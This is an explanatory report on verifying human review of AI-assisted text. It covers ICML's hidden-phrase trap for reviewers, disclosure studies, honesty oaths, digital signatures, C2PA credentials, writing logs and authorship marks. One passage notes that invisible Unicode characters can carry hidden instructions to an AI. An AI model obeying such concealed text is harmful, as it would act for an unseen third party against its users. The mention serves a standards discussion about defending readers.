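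The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. For every paper submitted to ICML, one author must be nominated as a reviewer. The organisers also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because the nominated reviewer had broken the ban, whether or not the co-authors had done anything wrong.

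Agarwal and colleagues first described all 506 reviewers as nominated reviewers, which implied that each one had caused a paper to be rejected. They corrected this on 26 March. Only 398 of the 506 were the nominated reviewers for the 497 rejected papers, so some must have been nominated for more than one. The other 108 had broken the same promise but weren't the nominated reviewer for any active submission, so the organisers had no paper to reject because of them.

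### The reviewers who escaped

The 795 reviews were about 1.5 percent of those under the no-AI policy. The true rate of rule-breaking must be higher, because the trap catches only people who give a chatbot the PDF and copy its answer. It misses reviewers who rewrite the answer or who find and remove the hidden instruction. The trap was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, give some idea of how much rule-breaking the organisers missed. After the conference had made its decisions, the researchers anonymously surveyed reviewers whom the organisers had not caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the no-AI policy, 165 (22.5 percent) said they had used a language model. Under the limited-use policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one explicitly forbidden use.

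Fewer than one in ten of those eligible answered the survey, and ICML's most highly rated reviewers were over-represented. Adjusting for the ratings barely changes the result, but reviewers who broke the rules may have been less likely to answer. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classified only 52 percent of those for papers under the no-AI policy as human-written and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. Pangram's "mixed" label has proved much less reliable than its "AI" label, so these results may overstate how often reviewers broke the policy.

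An unflagged review doesn't show that the reviewer kept the promise, though it gives the author no particular reason to think the reviewer broke it. Under the limited-use policy, 91.5 percent of surveyed reviewers said they had used a model, but the phrases appeared in only about 2.9 percent of reviews. A flag is strong evidence that a model was involved, but Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

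The ban did change some people's behaviour. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a no-AI policy or a limited-use policy to about 1,900 reviewers who had said they would accept either. Pangram classified 48 percent of the sampled reviews from the no-AI group as human-written, compared with 35 percent from the limited-use group. In a separate random comparison, the conference accepted papers at almost the same rate under both policies, 27.0 percent with no AI and 26.5 percent with limited use.

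Not everyone who broke the ban had lied when agreeing to it. A reviewer can sincerely promise not to use AI and later give in under deadline pressure. Respondents who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were allowed. Almost 10 percent of the reviewers surveyed weren't sure which policy had applied to them, even though ICML had displayed a reminder on every paper it assigned.

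The organisers had surveyed past reviewers and predicted that non-compliance would probably be "non-negligible, but not rampant" (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). They warned readers to take the survey answers with "a giant grain of salt", because the question was hypothetical and people like to look honest.

### Why so few papers mention AI

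Journals usually ask for a declaration after the writing is done, and very few published papers contain one. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. The estimated share of AI writing grew rapidly from 2023, and no faster at journals without a policy than at journals with one.

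He and Bu estimated this share from the adjectives in papers' abstracts, since language models favour some adjectives much more than people do. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 percent of abstracts by people and 11 percent of abstracts by a model. If it appears in 3 percent of this month's abstracts, the model probably wrote about a fifth of them:

(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 11%) = 3%

The real calculation uses all the adjectives together and finds the share that best fits their frequencies. It gives an estimate for a large group of papers but can't identify which of them involved AI.

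To count declarations, He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments sections of full papers for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to decide whether each passage described help with writing or some other use of AI in the research. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about 0.1 percent, disclosed help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of AI writing was still about 40 times as high as the share of papers that disclosed any.

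The study's title is a little unfair to the journals. Only 27 banned AI, and 3,556 allowed it if authors disclosed it, so most of the policies weren't meant to curb its use. The disclosure rate is a better test of the policies, but the ratio of 40 to one doesn't mean that 39 out of 40 authors lied. He and Bu can't separate light polishing, which some journals exempt, from wholesale drafting. Some journals collect declarations in a cover letter or an online form, so a search of the published paper won't find them. Other policies may have been too new to affect papers already submitted.

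Vague rules also give authors an excuse not to disclose AI use. Bradford, writing in The Scientist, quotes a critic, Glynn, who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends. *Fear of stigma blamed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) suggests that the disclosure rate may also be low because authors expect readers to trust them less if they disclose it.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a single medical journal, JAMA Network Open. The researchers ran 7,251 of its articles through the commercial detector Originality.ai. They counted an article as containing AI text if the detector gave a probability above one half that a model had written more than 10 percent of it. By that measure, 195 articles contained AI text, and the monthly rate rose from zero in January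 2022 to about 11 percent in March 2025. The researchers looked for declarations of AI use by searching the acknowledgments for the names of language models and reading each match.

The journal has a disclosure policy, but only 15 authors or teams had disclosed using a model for the writing. The detector flagged 195 articles, and only six of them, about 3 percent, carried such a disclosure.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The detector flagged up to 2.2 percent of articles in some months before ChatGPT existed. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 flags are mistakes. It also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors admitted using AI, perhaps because they had used it lightly. Still, false positives can't explain a rate of 11 percent, so we can safely conclude that many authors used AI without saying so.

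### Asking directly

Disclosure is much more common where authors have to fill in a section or a form. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which has a disclosure rule. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, the figure was 40 percent of accepted papers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found statements in 3.7 percent of engineering articles from 2025. These were concentrated at Elsevier, a publisher that asks for a separate declaration.

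| Papers | How authors were asked | Share disclosing AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | Most journals had a policy, but not all | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network Open, 2022 to early 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | Journal policy | 0.2% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | Varies; Elsevier asks for a separate declaration | 3.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | In the paper or on a submission checklist | 40% |
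| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | In a separate section of the paper | 64% |

These figures come from different years and fields, and computer scientists may use AI more than surgeons do and feel less embarrassed about it. The studies also measured different things, and Mohapatra and Pruthi counted help with tasks such as coding as well as writing. But the differences are so large that how a journal or conference asks probably explains part of them. Many authors who disclosed nothing may never have been asked.

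Authors mostly disclose uses of AI that few people object to. Editing appears in 96.5 percent of the ICLR statements. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that in a small sample, about 80 percent of disclosures mentioned proofreading or editing and only about 3.5 percent mentioned generating text. In surveys, researchers admit to generating text more often than that. An author who had a model draft the discussion section and then writes "we used AI to improve readability" misleads the reader with a true statement.

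Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It said that a language model had only polished the writing, had played no part in the ideas or experiments, and that the authors took full responsibility for the content. The teams weren't connected by shared authors. It is hard to believe that all 95 had used AI in exactly this way, although standard wording can be honest, and every litigator who signs under Rule 11 certifies the same four things. The copied paragraph contains an endorsement as well as a declaration of how the text was made, and copying it takes no more thought than ticking a box.

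Most disclosures contain no endorsement. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that only 23 percent of the ICLR statements and 2 percent of the EMNLP ones accepted responsibility for the work, although 71 percent of the 109 researchers they surveyed expected a disclosure to do so. ICLR's rules make authors responsible whether or not their disclosure says so.

Some false declarations are honest mistakes. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people came up with ideas and wrote, with or without AI. A week later, many misremembered whether an idea or sentence had been theirs or the AI's, and they made the most mistakes when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. A paper can take a year to write, so by the time an author fills in the declaration, she may believe she wrote a paragraph that a chatbot suggested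 months earlier.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed an online form that takes authors through the possible uses of AI one by one and then writes a disclosure statement for them. In a trial with 31 academics, the form produced longer and more complete statements than they wrote unaided, and it didn't make them less comfortable about disclosing. This should help people who forget or don't know what to report. The trial couldn't check whether the statements were true, and anyone who wants to hide their use of AI can still give false answers on the form.

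### Would a better pledge help?

Psychologists have tested whether people cheat less after promising to be honest. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game where they could gain money by evading tax. Some took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths that experts had proposed and selected. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion.

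The other 11 oaths had no significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best. A journal editor drafting a declaration about AI therefore has little reason to trust her instinct for what will work, and would do better to try several versions.

An earlier paper, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023), also found a small effect in online cheating games. Across seven studies with 7,566 participants, an oath multiplied the odds of cheating by about 0.79. If 30 percent of people would cheat without an oath, about 25 percent would cheat with one. The article notes that field studies had found mixed or no support for oaths. In its own experiments, the oath had no clear effect on people who were also committed to a partner. Most research papers have several authors, and one who wants to declare a colleague's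 use of AI may feel a similar conflict of loyalty.

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the journal PNAS that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. One experiment used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers. The change would have cost nothing, and governments and companies took an interest. In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published six further studies in which signing at the top made no difference. The next year, the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and PNAS retracted the 2012 paper.

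None of these experiments involved a declaration about AI. The games also measure cheating for small sums, while a researcher who admits to using AI may fear losing a publication or damaging her reputation. A well-tested pledge would probably persuade some people who are undecided about telling the truth, but it is unlikely to do much more, given how many ICML reviewers broke a ban after seeing a reminder of it on every paper.

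### What brings a false statement to light

Exposing a false declaration about how a text was written takes a confession, a record of the writing, or a way to detect AI. ICML's organisers had an unusually good way because they supplied the document that reviewers would upload, so they could hide a phrase in it. A newspaper editor who receives an op-ed can't do that. The method also becomes less effective over time, and several of the surveyed reviewers called it "already obsolete" because people and newer models could get around it.

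NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used a detector instead. Authors who submitted position papers, which argue for a point of view, had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had used it only for copy-editing or similarly minor work. The organisers ran the 969 submissions through Pangram and rejected 178 of them without the usual right of appeal. In 22 of these cases, the score alone would not have led to rejection, but the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing, while Pangram labelled at least half the text as AI-generated. The declarations had consequences only because the organisers could check them against a detector's results. The organisers wrote that, with so many apparent breaches, "relying on author declarations is insufficient".

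Errors such as invented references can expose a false endorsement or a careless guarantor without any detector. ICML's rules made invented content in a review punishable under both policies, so the organisers didn't need to know whether a chatbot had supplied it. Many reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey wanted enforcement to hold people to the reviews they sign instead of policing their use of AI. But about 17 percent of the reviewers who had used AI said they would hesitate to stand behind at least some of the substantive claims in their own reviews.

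Plenty of false endorsements also go undiscovered. If someone signs a text unread and it happens to be correct, nothing in it will show that she didn't read it. But a reader who relies on that text still gets the facts right, whereas a reader who believes a false declaration about how a text was made is misled about what the declaration was meant to tell her. A false endorsement is dangerous when the text contains a mistake that its readers can't recognise, like the reply about stomach viruses.

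## Can a signer prove that the review took place?

A signer can prove that a text hasn't changed since she signed it, and software can record much of how she wrote it. Neither shows that she read the final version carefully. The best evidence of a review is an account of the specific checks she made, such as which figures she compared with which document, because readers can repeat some of them.

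### What a digital signature proves

Suppose the chemist at the water company approves the letter about lead and puts a *digital signature* on it. He clicks a button, and software does the rest:

1. The signing software calculates a *hash* of the letter, a number that depends on every character in it. If somebody later alters a single digit, the hash will almost certainly change.
2. The software combines the hash with the chemist's *private key*, a secret number, and attaches the result to the letter. This result is the signature.
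3. A customer's software calculates the hash of the letter she received. It then uses the chemist's *public key*, which he has published, to recover the hash that he signed. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the letter.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

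signing: 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

checking: 16³ mod 33 = 4

The customer gets back the 4 that the chemist's software started with. If somebody had changed a lead reading on the way, the customer's software might calculate a hash of 9, which doesn't match the 4. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which is meant to stop anyone from working out the private key from the public one.

A match shows that someone used the chemist's key on exactly this letter. It reveals little about the key's owner, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) explained in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*. He had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever doing the calculation himself: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." A rogue program could show him one document and sign another, or steal his key. So a judge who sees a valid digital signature doesn't know whether the key's owner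 agreed to the document, "or even if she ever saw it".

Schneier thought a small, trusted device with its own screen would solve much of this problem. It would stop rogue software from swapping the documents, but its owner could still press the button without reading the screen. A digital signature supports only one of the five claims a person can make by signing, "I am this person", and only if the owner has kept the key secret and someone reliable has confirmed whose it is.

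Vendors of signing tools make larger claims for them. *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”* (2026), a vendor's post on a European Commission forum, proposes that a real person sign each text on their own device, whether or not AI helped to write it. Its slogan is "Accountability, not purity". A commenter replied that a signature alone doesn't rule out a bot, and suggested requiring a physical gesture such as a fingerprint. That would show that somebody was present, but not that they had read the text, because the caseworker with 300 letters a day could give a fingerprint for each one without reading it.

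Some websites make people scroll through a contract and tick boxes before they can accept it. A 2004 mailing-list post, *dual-use digital signature vulnerability*, points out that a digital signature can't replace these steps, which at least require some effort to view the document. Scrolling is still poor evidence of reading, because people often accept terms and conditions online without reading them.

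### Credentials for machines and people

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI, uses digital signatures in its standard for recording a file's history. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a *manifest*, a bundle of statements about how a file was made and edited. A hash ties the statements to the file, and a signature protects them from tampering. Software that checks a manifest tests only whether it belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering. The coalition deliberately avoids judging whether the information is good or bad.

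The device or program that makes a manifest normally signs it. According to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the coalition has concentrated on identifying machines since version 2.0 of the standard, and it recommends specifications from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) for identifying people and organisations. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets someone prove control of a digital identity and record their role in making a file.

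The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* describes two ways of adding an identity. A large organisation such as a newspaper can sign with its own certificate, while an individual can use a third party that collects and verifies evidence of who they are. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) summarise the purpose as answering "Who is taking accountability?" Adding an identity is optional.

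The software's signature on the water company's letter could show which program produced the file and whether AI edited it. An identity credential could show that the letter came from the company, protecting customers from forgeries. Neither would show that anyone compared the lead readings with the laboratory's report. The standard lets other groups define new kinds of statement, so somebody could create one for reviews, but the signature would prove only who made the statement.

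### Credentials that survive copying

Attached metadata is easy to lose when people copy text, so C2PA added a workaround to version 2.3 of its standard in December 2025. Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every letter and symbol, has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of the character before them. Each one can represent a different value of a byte, so software can write a whole manifest in them and place it after the last visible word.

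A customer who copies the entire letter into an email also copies the manifest. If she copies only the opening paragraph, she leaves the manifest behind, and if she copies only the last, she may include it, but the hash will no longer match. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements this method, the standard reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible.

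Some of the people who maintain Unicode object to the method. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) points out that it uses valid characters in a way the Unicode rules don't allow. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes that programs display such misplaced characters as missing symbols, because attackers can use invisible text to deceive readers or give an AI hidden instructions. If programs did this, a letter with a 2,000-byte manifest would end in about 2,000 small boxes.

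Under C2PA's implementation guidance, the manifest can instead be kept in an online repository, separate from the text. The water company could also simply publish the signed letter on its website, where customers could compare it with the copy they received.

### Recording the writer at work

Other tools record how somebody wrote a text. In *HUMANLY*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them, including their own, Humanly, which they released in July.

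| Record | What it captures | What it misses | What it costs in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision history, as replayed by Draftback | How the text grew and changed | Most of what the writer did outside the document | Others can see discarded drafts |
| Keystroke log | Each key press and its timing | Where the words came from, if the writer copied them from another screen | It exposes typing habits and every false start |
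| Authorship report, such as Grammarly Authorship | How much the writer typed, pasted or took from built-in AI | Help from other devices | The provider holds a record of how the person writes |
| Humanly certificate | Typing, pasting, use of the built-in AI, and when the writer left the workspace and came back | What the writer did while away | All of the above, plus a record of absences |

Humanly lets a teacher decide in advance whether students may use AI, and for what. Students then write inside the program, which logs the session and issues a digitally signed certificate with a replay. In a trial with 30 writers and 30 people who inspected certificates, the inspectors rated the certificates' fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5 on average. The writers rated their side of the system 3.73, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording.

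AI agents can now operate a keyboard, so Humanly also estimates whether a person did the typing. It flagged 17 of the 20 sessions in which an agent wrote the text and none of the 17 human sessions. Seventeen human sessions are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can dictate a chatbot's answer or type it in from her phone, and the log will still record a real person at work. They say a certificate is not a verdict on authorship and can't rule out every kind of outside help. They also think writers should know what the system logs, who can see it and how long it is kept. This matters to a journalist because the replay might include the name of a confidential source that she typed and then deleted.

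These tools have a more basic limitation as proof of review. A doctor who spends ten minutes checking an AI-drafted reply against a patient's file, finds no mistakes and changes nothing may produce almost the same log as one who spends ten minutes on the phone. Humanly could even make careful work look suspicious, because it marks frequent exits from the workspace as an anomaly. A writer who checks facts has to leave often, unless someone has loaded the sources into the program.

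### Scoring a person's contribution

A provider that stores a user's prompts could try to calculate how much of the finished text came from her. Xie and colleagues proposed such a score in 2026. Like likelihood-based detectors, it measures how much a text surprises a language model. If the user's prompt makes the text much less surprising, the score credits her with supplying much of its information:

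human contribution = 1 − (surprise with the prompt ÷ surprise without it)

A text with a surprise of 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it would score as 60 percent human. The score agreed with 96 percent of people's judgements about which of two texts had more human input.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, October 2026) showed that users can easily raise the score by padding their requests with meaningless material. Once padded, a request that supplied only an article's title scored higher than one that supplied its key ideas.

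One experiment tested seven models on 300 news items each. The same padding was added to each finished article, and the evaluator scored the article with the matching padding in the prompt either shown or hidden. Showing the padding raised the score in all 2,100 cases, by an average of 32 to 51 points depending on the model. In another test, the same articles from one model averaged 85 percent human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15 percent when it had only the ordinary part of the request.

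The manipulation works because the score measures how well a prompt predicts the words, not whether those words matter. Amin and colleagues also identify a problem that a better formula couldn't fix. The stored conversation looks the same whether a user typed a prompt herself or pasted it from another chatbot. If her contribution is 80 percent in the first case and zero in the second, an evaluator who answers 40 percent is wrong by 40 points either way, and any other answer is further off in one of the two cases. In general, the worst possible error is at least half of the contribution in dispute.

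This is a worst case, and Amin and colleagues accept that estimates can be accurate on average, so their result is compatible with the finding that Claude Fable 5.2 usually identified who had supplied a text's ideas. That finding may still depend on the material. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers' scores on a similar task fell from about 90 to 60 percent once they removed clues in the writing style. Amin and colleagues used only English news and scientific abstracts, and each model scored its own output. They conclude that claims about an individual document need evidence of how it was produced, such as authenticated logs or revision histories. Those records have the gaps already described, and even a perfect measure of contribution wouldn't show whether the user had checked the result.

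### Marks for human-written books

Several organisations sell or give away marks that certify human authorship. The Reuters Institute describes how one of them, ProudlyHuman, works. Alan Finkel, formerly Australia's Chief Scientist, founded it with Trevor Woods after declaring in his 2023 book that he had written it without AI. ProudlyHuman began with books and long articles, and has since certified a Guardian Australia columnist and the design of a sapphire and diamond ring.

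An applicant for ProudlyHuman's mark confirms an email address and phone number, passes a test meant to exclude bots, and pays. She then declares that she used no more than a minimal amount of generative AI. For text, ProudlyHuman combines the results of several detectors and refuses the mark if the estimated probability of AI writing is too high. A person reviews unclear cases, and applicants can appeal. ProudlyHuman also checks that the published version matches the one it examined, and it considers complaints from readers. Finkel says that when a work fails, they report only that they "could not confirm that it was human-written", since the author may be innocent.

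The No AI Movement offers a free label based only on the author's declaration and a paid one that involves an audit. Books by People sells memberships to publishers that want their titles validated. A reader who sees one of these marks would have to look up its rules to learn whether anyone had examined the book.

ProudlyHuman's mark is essentially a declaration of how a text was written, backed by detectors. That makes it more reliable than the author's word alone, but detectors are weak on text that a person or a new model has reworked. The mark should still appeal to readers who want to hear from another human being. It doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts, so a history of the Crimean War with half its dates wrong could qualify.

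### Evidence of checking

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that the sentence "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" is often true but weak, partly because readers can't learn from it whether the author reviewed the output or verified the sources. He proposes describing how AI contributed to a text separately from how people evaluated it. Somebody may have reviewed a machine-generated text in full, or reviewed a text poorly even though there is a complete record of its production.

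One way to document a review is to keep a dated log that lists each factual claim, the source the reviewer compared it with, and the result. Nobody has to trust the whole log, because readers can test a sample. Suppose a log lists 20 claims as correct, but four of them don't match their sources. A reader who checks three at random has about an even chance of finding a mismatch:

1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18) ≈ 0.51

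If ten readers each did this independently, they would almost certainly find one. A reviewer who expects such tests has good reason to review the text before signing.

A log can still be false. A chatbot could write one in seconds, and if the text happened to be accurate, every entry would pass the test. If the chatbot had compared each claim with its source, the reader would get an accurate text, but the signer would have lied about who checked it. A digital signature and a trusted timestamp can at least show that the log existed on a certain date, so nobody can write one after a complaint and backdate it. The EU's code of practice doesn't require publishers to document individual reviews, so keeping such logs would be voluntary.

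Marked corrections can be stronger evidence than a log. If the AI's draft gave a lead reading of 2 micrograms per litre and the chemist changed it to the laboratory's figure of 12, he had almost certainly looked at the report. But many of the physicians in Biro's experiment edited a draft and still left its error in, so making many edits proves little. A draft that was right from the start also gives the reviewer nothing to correct. An employer could still test the reviewer by planting a few errors in drafts, counting how many were caught, and removing the rest before anything went out.

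Questioning the signer about the text tests whether she understands it, which even a long list of corrections may not show. Questions work best in conversation, since someone who replies by email can ask a chatbot for the answers. Even then, good answers show what she knows at the time of the interview, and she may have learned it after she signed.

### A statement that readers can test

For most texts, a full log would be too much work. A short statement can provide some of the same evidence. The chemist might add this to the letter about lead:

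> I compared all six lead readings in this letter with laboratory report 1147 of 9 October 2026. One was wrong, and I corrected it. I checked the legal limit against the current regulations. I did not check the map of streets with lead pipes, which the maintenance department supplied. An AI model drafted the letter from my notes.
>
> Colin Hartley, senior chemist, 12 October 2026. Questions: extension 214.

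He could instead have written "I take full responsibility for this letter" and signed his name. The two statements let a customer test different things.

| What a customer may want to know | "I take full responsibility" | The detailed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Are the lead readings right? | She has to find the source herself | She can ask for report 1147 and compare six numbers |
| Which parts has the signer not checked? | She can't tell | The map |
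| Could the signer judge the chemistry? | Only if she already knows who he is | He gives his job, which the company can confirm |
| Did he sign before the letter went out? | She can't tell without a date | He gives a date, which a timestamp could support |
| Did he read it attentively? | She can't tell | She can't tell, but she can ring him and ask |

"I take full responsibility" is mainly a promise about what the signer will do if something goes wrong, so a customer can hardly prove it false on the day she receives the letter. She can prove the detailed statement false if one of the six readings differs from the report, even if nobody has been harmed. The detailed statement is also harder to copy from someone else. Ninety-five teams of ICLR authors submitted the same paragraph word for word, and it fitted all their papers because it mentioned no particular figure or source.

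The detailed statement takes longer to write and may worry the company's lawyers. It could also lower readers' trust, as the longer notices did in the experiment with ChatGPT's news articles. A lazy signer could list nearly everything as unchecked. But a careful company would read the list before sending the letter and have someone who knows where the pipes are check the map.

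## Where is a signature enough, and where is more needed?

A chemist can write "I take full responsibility" without taking the time to compare six lead readings with a laboratory report. Conscientious people will make the comparison anyway. But a safeguard also has to work on selfish signers, who will check a text only if skipping the check is likely to leave them worse off than doing it.

### When checking pays

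For a purely self-interested signer, checking a draft is worthwhile if

c < p × q × L

The cost of checking is c, and p is the chance that the draft contains an error. The chance that somebody finds the error and traces it to the signer is q, and L is what she then loses in money, work or reputation. Her expected loss from signing the draft unread is p × q × L.

The numbers in these examples are invented. In each one, checking costs $900 and catches every error.

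| Situation | p | q | L | Expected loss | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors often go unnoticed, and the penalty is modest | 10% | 50% | $10,000 | $500 | No |
| Errors nearly always come to light, and the penalty is heavy | 10% | 95% | $30,000 | $2,850 | Yes |
| Errors nearly always come to light and the penalty is heavy, but the model makes fewer of them | 3% | 95% | $30,000 | $855 | No |
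| Errors nearly always come to light, but the penalty is modest | 10% | 95% | $10,000 | $950 | Yes, just |

A better model can let more errors reach readers if the signer stops checking. In the example, when ten drafts in 100 contained an error, the signer checked every draft and no errors reached her readers. With the better model, only three drafts in 100 contain an error, but she no longer checks them, so all three reach her readers.

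Real checks also miss errors. If a signer catches only a third of them, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, checking cuts her expected loss by only a third. Even with a heavy penalty and near-certain discovery, this saves her $950, barely more than the check costs.

The formula leaves out the harm to readers. If an error in the letter about lead would do $200,000 of damage to the water company's customers, an unchecked draft costs them $20,000 on average. A signer who faces a modest penalty and an even chance of discovery considers only her own average loss of $500.

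Self-interest also affects which errors a signer looks for. A lawyer can quickly confirm that the cases in a brief exist, and the other side will probably notice if they don't. Reading every case to make sure it supports her argument takes much longer, and the other side may never notice a subtle misreading. She therefore has good reason to do the quick check and skip the long one, although a misreading could harm her client more.

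People don't follow the formula exactly. Many check because they would be ashamed not to, and others skip a check that would have been worth the effort, perhaps because they trust the model too much. Still, the formula helps explain why signatures fail in some places more than others.

### Signers with nothing to lose

If L is close to zero, even certain discovery would not make checking worthwhile. A person with no savings, licence or reputation can promise to answer for a text but has almost nothing to lose. Anyone can get into that position online by inventing a name.

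Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when people can easily replace their names. Someone who misbehaves under one name can start again under another, without the bad reputation. People can still cooperate a good deal if they treat newcomers poorly until those newcomers build a good record. This protects readers but is hard on honest newcomers, who look just like the cheats.

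A pseudonym can also carry a reputation that its owner wants to keep. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, Brennan and Pettit (2004) accept that someone can escape disgrace by changing names, but argue that people want to be well thought of online too, even under separate identities. Someone who has answered questions about tenancy law under the same pseudonym for nine years may have more to lose than a stranger who signs with his real name. Readers should therefore care more about a name's history than about whether it is the writer's legal name.

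### Errors that nobody traces

In 2010 a scandal over American home repossessions showed how long false signatures can go unnoticed. To repossess a home, a mortgage company often had to give the court a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the facts. Companies had a few employees sign these statements in bulk, which became known as robo-signing. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reports that Jeffrey Stephan of Ally Financial, who was supposed to review 10,000 cases a month, admitted he had never read the paperwork. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010) describes similar testimony that people at other large companies had signed thousands of documents and backdated some.

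The admissions came out because some homeowners fought their cases and had the signers questioned under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. When a homeowner didn't contest the case, nobody had a reason to question the signer, so q was probably tiny for most of these documents. The companies said they didn't believe they had wrongly repossessed anyone's home, but in November 2010 the research service still couldn't say whether that was true.

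A court may need more than a signature when nobody is arguing the other side. It could pick some uncontested filings at random and question the people who signed them.

### Does a famous name soften the penalty?

The penalty may also depend on who signs. In the Fortune commentary *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, Dhawan (2026) contrasts Druckenmiller, whom the Journal defended, with the novelists Mia Ballard and Jerry Falade, who lost lucrative book deals after being accused of using AI. She thinks Druckenmiller got off lightly because his clients and readers care about his financial views and don't mind whether he chose every word.

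The comparison isn't quite fair, because a publisher buys a novel largely for its prose, while a newspaper runs an investor's op-ed largely for its opinion. Ricardo Hausmann's Harvard professorship also didn't help him at the Financial Times, which bans AI in writing. A publisher's rules seem to matter at least as much as the writer's standing. Dhawan's own examples include another novelist, H.M. Wolfe, who kept a seven-figure deal after similar accusations. Dhawan attributes this to Wolfe's firm denials and devoted fans, and to general doubts about detectors.

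Experiments on the penalty for using AI give a mixed picture:

- Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, had 1,970 people rate the same news article. A notice that AI had assisted lowered the ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the drop didn't depend significantly on the author's race or gender.
- Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) asked 578 people about the morality of using AI for tasks such as diagnosing cancer. They found it more acceptable in high-status organisations than in low-status ones.
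- Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, found across 13 studies that people pay workers less if they use AI. In one experiment from an earlier version, *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), people offered a graphic designer an average of $33 if she was going to use AI and $47 if nobody mentioned it. Salaried staff and freelancers suffered similar cuts, but the penalty was weaker where contracts restricted cuts in pay.

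These penalties are all for using AI, whereas L in the formula is what a signer loses when a text she vouched for turns out to be false. The best evidence on that loss comes from retracted scientific papers. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019) found that a retraction substantially reduced citations of less eminent co-authors' earlier work, but hardly reduced citations of eminent co-authors' earlier work. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that authors often leave scientific publishing after a retraction, especially inexperienced ones.

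If the same happens with AI-assisted papers, the professor has less to fear from skimming the draft than the junior author does, although her name is probably what persuades people to trust the paper. According to Nover, Gigot's test for the Journal's contributors includes what he called "standing and credibility". Someone with standing may well know the subject, but their standing is a poor sign that they fear being wrong.

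### One name on a thousand articles

However much a signer has to lose, she can't check more than she has time to read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. For 1,000 articles of 800 words each, that means

1,000 × 800 ÷ 238 ≈ 3,360 minutes, or 56 hours

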